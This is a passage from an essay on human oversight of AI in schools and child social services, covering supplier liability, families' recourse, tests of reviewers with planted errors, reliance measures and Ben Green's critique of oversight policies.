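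If suppliers had to pay only for missed guns, they would have a reason to make their software very sensitive. Under the formula in the radiology study, treating a missed gun as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would justify an alert whenever the chance of a gun exceeded about 0.1%. If a missed gun were treated as 100 times as bad, the threshold would be about 1%. A supplier that also had to pay for the harm from false alarms would have to consider that harm when setting the threshold. Too much liability for false alarms, however, could lead it to miss real weapons. Carder (2026) notes in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that one district's detection system identified six real firearms.

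European law has moved some way towards holding suppliers liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it might help a pupil who needed treatment after a false alarm. It would not compensate a pupil for a wrong mark, or a family whose distress over an unnecessary investigation fell short of a medical condition.

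The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things. The worry that nobody will answer for a decision is about accountability, and a service can address it by naming one person who must explain the decision to the family, whoever was at fault. Several parties can then be liable at once, each for what it controlled. Holding Omnilert liable for careless review would not excuse the principal for failing to check, or the officers for how they treated the boys. The Lawyers' Committee takes much the same approach. It is suing the supplier but also insists that no AI system relieves officials of their duty to "exercise independent judgment".

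This division still leaves hard cases. A named person can explain a decision only if the supplier tells her how the product works. A court also has to decide how much control each party really had, and a professional with no time to check may have had little, even if her contract made her fully responsible.

### What a family needs to challenge a decision

A family can't challenge a decision it doesn't know about. The mother of the boy who comes to school hungry will know a social worker has visited, but may not know that a risk score or an AI-written summary played a part. The law sometimes requires the council to tell her, but she also needs an explanation she can use.

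Researchers who study recourse have concentrated on explanations that tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. Ji points out that this takes the system's target for granted. A loan applicant may find it useful to hear that they would have qualified with a slightly higher income, but a mother gains little from learning that her son's score would have been lower with two fewer referrals, since she can't change the past. She needs to know which facts about her family the council relied on, so that she can say, for example, that one of the referrals was about a different family, or that her sister gives the boy breakfast.

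Someone who disputes a decision needs the evidence behind it. In Lawrence, monitoring software flagged a photography class's work as nudity and automatically deleted the pictures from the pupils' school accounts. Pupils who had kept copies could show that it was a false alarm. Similarly, a parent who disputes an AI summary lacks the evidence to challenge it if the council has already deleted the recording.

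Getting information about the system as a whole can be harder still. Pupils in Lawrence sued their school district in August 2025 over its monitoring, and later asked for records about its switch to another product. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* reports that the district sought almost $13,000 to process the requests. A federal judge found that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith, and ordered it to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs. Few families could have brought this records challenge, and the lawsuit over monitoring was still unresolved in July 2026.

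The person who hears a complaint must be able to change the result. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can investigate how a council reached a decision but can't replace a properly made judgement just because the family disagrees with it. A mother who thinks a social worker followed a score without considering her son's circumstances therefore needs a record of the worker's reasons. If the file contains only the score and a signature, she can at least ask whether anyone exercised judgement.

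Children usually depend on an adult to complain for them, and that adult may be the parent whose conduct is in question. A child in that position needs an independent advocate and an explanation in words he understands. He may also need someone to tell him he can disagree.

Even a successful challenge helps only if the correction reaches everyone who acted on the mistake. If a council removes a false statement from a mother's file but the school keeps its own copy, a teacher may still treat her as dangerous. Some decisions also take effect before anyone can appeal. The girl in Tennessee spent the night in a cell before her parents could speak to her, and the boy at Kenwood was in handcuffs before he knew what the camera had picked up.

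## What working oversight requires and how to test it

Complaints and appeals usually come after a decision has affected a child. A service needs a reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes earlier, but appointing one doesn't show that mistakes are being caught. The service has to work out what the reviewer needs and then test whether she catches them.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. By their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

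- causal power: she can change the system's output or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response;
- self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task may prevent;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Suppose a social worker reviews the AI summary that left out the hungry boy's aunt. She has to remember the aunt or have the recording, and she must be able to restore the sentence before anyone relies on the record. She also has to be alert enough to notice the gap, and to care more about the record than about clearing her queue. All four conditions are necessary, and a service can check each one separately.

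| Condition | How it can fail | What the service can check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Colleagues have acted on the draft before she corrects it | Reject a test output and trace whether anyone still receives it |
| Epistemic access | She can't open the recording or the earlier file | Give her drafts with known errors and see whether her screen holds enough to find them |
| Self-control | She reviews forty drafts at the end of a shift | Compare how many errors she catches early and late in the day |
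| Fitting intentions | Her manager measures only her speed | Ask staff in confidence what happens to people who reject outputs |

The check on causal power would probably have exposed the problem at Kenwood High School, where the principal could still pass a gun alert to the police after staff had cancelled it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write software, recommends tracing a proposed action from approval to its final effect to see whether a rejection blocks every path. The guide reports that its author's own approval queue failed this audit.

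*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes similar checks for European law, such as confirming that a person can take control at any time. These checks take little effort and are worth doing, but a system can pass them all even if nobody uses the controls.

The conditions may also affect each other. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with its crash. A teacher whose corrections never change anything might stop looking for reasons to make them, although people who feel less informed do not necessarily check less.

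Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because it depends on the setting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that they also do not test their framework on real reviewers. Some of the same researchers later worked on *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer could appear to meet all four conditions and still be ineffective, so a service needs to know how many errors remain after her review.

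### Why agreement rates mislead

The easiest figure to collect is how often reviewers accept the AI's output, but it is a poor measure of whether they catch errors. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 98% of outputs, only two percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on oversight of AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its outputs. That conclusion is reasonable after 1,000 outputs, when a perfect reviewer would almost certainly have found something to reject, but unfair after a small batch, which may contain no errors.

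Setting a target for rejections would not help. A reviewer who rejected 2% of outputs at random would have the same 98% agreement rate as the perfect reviewer, but on average she would catch fewer than one of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends reading a sample of cases alongside the figures.

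### Planted errors

A more informative measure is the catch rate:

catch rate = planted errors that reviewers correct ÷ planted errors that they receive.

The service takes outputs it knows are sound, puts a serious error into some of them, and mixes these into the ordinary work. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. In undercover tests in the United States in 2015, investigators reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

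A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the service also has to count the sound outputs that she wrongly changes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend signal detection theory for tests of this kind. A standard measure from that theory combines the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(rate of wrong changes),

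where z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of sound drafts has a d′ of about 2.2. A colleague who catches 90% but wrongly changes 40% has a d′ of about 1.5. The colleague catches more errors because she is more suspicious, although she is worse at telling good drafts from bad. A council might still prefer her for a task where a missed error could cost a life.

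When a council tests its reviews by planting errors, the kind of error matters as much as the number. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the other seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The reviewers were software, but a social worker faces the same difficulty when a summary leaves out an aunt. If a council plants only wrong names and dates, which are easy to spot, it will overestimate its reviews.

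Even varied planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examined automated checks on software that turns questions into database queries. Checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of the planted errors, but the full scoring system held back only 44% of the software's own wrong answers. People may not show the same gap, but a service can guard against it by having a second person check a random sample of real drafts against the recordings, without seeing the first reviewer's corrections.

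A planted false statement about a mother must never reach her real file, so the council should use invented families or old cases with the details changed, and remove every test item before anyone can act on it. It should tell staff that tests take place, but not when. It should also promise not to hold a single missed error against anyone, or staff may start rejecting good drafts to protect themselves.

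Few organisations have published results from tests like this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that even the leading AI developers have not run, or at least not shared, a test of whether the people who review their AI agents' activity catch planted flaws. It proposes counting the flaws that both the software and the human reviewers miss. A council could likewise count those that both a social worker and her manager miss, since the ChatGPT-assisted court report in Victoria got past both.

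### What 100 hours of checking achieves

Suppose a council's software drafts 1,000 visit records a month and 2% of them contain a serious error. If social workers spend six minutes checking each draft, the council pays for 100 hours of checking a month.

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 7.1 hours |
| 30% | 6 | 14 | 16.7 hours |

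The council spends the same amount in both cases, and its records of who checked each draft look the same. But with the lower catch rate, eight more families each month have a serious error in their records.

To find out which row it is in, the council needs enough planted errors. For a 95% margin of error m around a catch rate c, the usual approximation is

number of planted errors = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ m².

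With a catch rate of 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points either way, this gives about 81 errors. Checking them would take roughly eight extra hours, plus the time to write them. A margin of 5 points would require about 323 errors. If ten social workers shared the 81 errors, each would see about eight, and the margin for one person would be more than 30 points either way. The council can therefore use the test to assess its review process, but not to rank staff fairly.

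Planting errors may also raise the measured rate above what it was before the tests began, because reviewers who find errors more often tend to look harder. If the council added 20 a month, it would double the number of bad drafts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this effect as an advantage, because regular planted faults keep people in the habit of checking.

### Keeping a right answer and changing a wrong one

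Planting errors in the AI's advice tests whether a reviewer rejects bad advice, but she should also accept good advice when her own answer is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines a rate for how often people do each. Measuring either rate requires the reviewer to record her own answer before she sees the AI's.

- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her own correct answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.
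- Relative AI reliance is the share in which she adopts the AI's correct answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.

The two rates leave out cases where her first answer matches the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell in those cases whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgement.

A school could test a science teacher with 200 old exam answers that a senior panel has already marked right or wrong. Suppose she and the software both judge 150 correctly and 10 wrongly, only she is correct on another 10, and only the software is correct on the remaining 30. Alone, she would score 160 and the software 180. After seeing the software's verdicts, she keeps 7 of the 10 correct judgements it contradicts, a self-reliance of 70%, and adopts 12 of the 30 that only it got right, an AI reliance of 40%. If she changes nothing else, she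 finishes with 169, which is better than her score alone but worse than the software's. Even if she kept all her correct judgements, she would have to adopt more than 20 of the 30 to beat the software.

Schemmer and colleagues found a similar imbalance when 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was set up to be wrong half the time. When the AI disagreed with a correct first answer, participants kept their answer 72% of the time, but when it correctly disagreed with a wrong one, they switched only 30% of the time. Among participants who were also shown which words led to the AI's verdict, the rate of switching to the correct answer rose to 39%, while the rate of keeping a correct answer hardly changed. With or without the highlighted words, participants were not significantly more accurate after the AI's advice than before it.

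These rates don't show why something went wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between following an AI too much or too little overall and being unable to tell its good advice from its bad. The science teacher may underrate the software, in which case the school could show her how often it is right. If she can't tell which of its verdicts to trust, she needs better information about each one.

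*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance in ways like these. Twenty of them mainly studied members of the public or other novices, so their figures may not apply to experienced teachers.

### Ways to improve the review

If the tests show that reviewers miss too much, the service can change how they work. The usual measures all take time, and several have little evidence to support them.

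Having people judge the case before they see the AI's output has the best support in laboratory studies. Raees and Papangelis list it, along with getting a second opinion, among the measures that improved reliance, while showing how uncertain the AI was had no effect. Sterz and colleagues say it seems to reduce anchoring but makes people like the system less. It did not improve the accuracy of the 59 trainee teachers who predicted grades. It can also use up most of the time the software was meant to save if a teacher has to mark every essay first. A sensible compromise is to have her mark a random tenth of the essays before seeing the AI's output, which also provides the data for the two reliance rates.

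Many services ask staff for reasons only when they reject an output. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a person who must file a report after each override may let an output stand even when she doubts it. Requiring a reason for agreement too would remove that incentive. It might also make her check how the AI reached its answer, which people can examine less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Nobody appears to have tested this requirement on teachers or social workers. At one minute a draft, it would take council staff about 17 hours a month, and they could soon be pasting in the same sentence each time. Having to name a fact from the visit that the draft gets right would make that harder.

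Team discussion may have helped in the Colorado child protection trial, but the trial had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams. Grimon and Mills found that the tool narrowed gaps between groups of children more when teams were larger. If five people each spent six minutes on every one of the council's drafts, the checking would take 500 hours of staff time, compared with 100 for one person. That may be worth the time when deciding whether to investigate a family, but hardly for an ordinary visit note.

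Without protected time for checking, the other measures are unlikely to last. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its programmers to double their output. As AI produced more code, a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. We would expect this trend if the work outgrew the time for checking it, though some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully. If the council's software saves ten minutes of writing per draft, it saves 167 hours a month, and checking takes 100 of those hours. A council that can't find those 100 hours has already used the saved time for something else. If the software saves only five minutes per draft, checking takes more time than the software saves.

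Regular practice without AI should help reviewers keep the skill they need to spot errors, and Peh and colleagues recommend testing people's own understanding with the AI switched off. The case for practice rests mostly on the colonoscopy studies, which differ on how much skill doctors lose, and none of them tested whether practice prevents the loss. Practice would take fairly little time, though. If social workers wrote one record in ten themselves, they would spend ten more minutes writing each of those records but six fewer checking it, and the council's monthly saving would fall from 67 hours to 60.

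Some services may prefer to have a second AI do the checking. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), AI models checked program code for security flaws using notes from another tool, some of which were false. False assurances that the code contained a safeguard lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did no significant harm because the models tended to check them. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's smaller gain could have been due to chance. Checking code is very different from social work, but a council that uses a second AI should test it with false reassurances, such as "no concerns about the uncle", as well as false alarms.

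### Ben Green's objection

These measures all aim to improve human oversight, but Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should stop relying on it as the main protection. He examined 41 policy documents that restrict fully automated decisions, stress human discretion or demand "meaningful" human input. None of those demanding meaningful input defined it precisely. He also reviewed the research and found that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides often make decisions worse.

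His more distinctive objection is that the rules do harm even when everyone follows them. An agency can adopt a flawed tool, reassure the public that a person makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Officials can praise a tool for being more accurate than their staff and then defend it by saying the same staff will correct its errors.

Green's example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. If the court doubted the score's quality, it should have examined the score more closely instead of trusting judges to correct it.

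Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in two stages before using it. The agency first writes a report on whether the tool crosses a moral red line, how much individual discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the tool has proved in independent testing. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must also show by experiment that people can provide it, testing first with members of the public and then with its own practitioners. The public or an elected body then decides whether to approve the tool. Green suggests the following starting points for dividing the work.

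| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool less trustworthy | Mostly or only people, with AI where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Tool more trustworthy | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with AI where research shows a benefit |

The best evidence against his pessimism is the Colorado trial, where children seem to have benefited even though social workers were free to disregard the score. But the trial is also a good example of the testing he wants. It gives a county some reason to trust that tool when similar teams use it, but doesn't justify trusting an untested tool just because staff can override it.

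Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for a risk score, such as the chance that a child will enter care, because nobody can look up the right answer. It is much less convincing for the transcript of a visit, because a social worker with the recording can check a disputed sentence in a minute.

The practical objections to his proposal are stronger. A small council can't run its own experiments, and while it waits for evidence, its staff go on making mistakes that nobody requires them to justify. Green answers that an agency that rejects a tool can still pursue other reforms. A national body could also run one trial for many councils, although each would still have to test its own reviewers. Approval should lapse when the supplier changes the model, since the old results may no longer apply.

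Part of his argument holds even if oversight works perfectly. A reviewer who corrects every false alarm from software that reads pupils' messages does not help a pupil who objects to anyone reading them. Better review might even make the software harder to challenge, because the school could point to its excellent record.

### When a service should not use AI

A service can compare the errors that get past its reviewers with those in work its staff do unaided. If e is the share of AI drafts with a serious error, c is the catch rate, and h is the share of staff-written records with a serious error, using AI results in fewer errors only when

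e × (1 − c) < h, or equivalently c > 1 − h/e.

In the council's case e is 2%. If 1% of its staff's own records contain a serious error, reviewers need a catch rate above 50%, so only the 70% team passes. If the staff's own rate is 0.5%, reviewers need a catch rate above 75%, and neither team passes. A council that has never measured its staff's errors can't do this calculation, and it should not assume that they are rare. If the AI makes fewer serious errors than the staff do, the council has no reason on this count to refuse it, even if reviewers catch nothing.

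The formula treats all serious errors as equally bad, which they are not. An invented report of suicidal thoughts may do more damage than several appointments left out of a record. Even if the average error rate is acceptable, a council could therefore keep AI out of records of suspected abuse and use it for routine reviews.

A service can rule out AI for some tasks before doing the arithmetic. If a council deletes recordings before social workers have checked the summaries, it should either keep the recordings for longer or stop using the summaries. If checking a record properly takes longer than writing it, the tool is worth using only if it makes the record better. A service should also keep a task for people if they learn judgement by doing it, as trainee social workers do when they explain what the facts of a visit mean, unless it has shown that it can teach that skill another way.

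A review can also come too late. When an AI tutor answers a pupil at nine in the evening, nobody checks the answer first, and a teacher who reads the conversation the next day can't stop the pupil from seeing a wrong explanation or a cruel remark. The school therefore has to rely on tests done before pupils use the tutor. If neither the school nor the supplier can show how the tutor responds when a child is confused, upset or trying to misuse it, the school should not let pupils use it alone.
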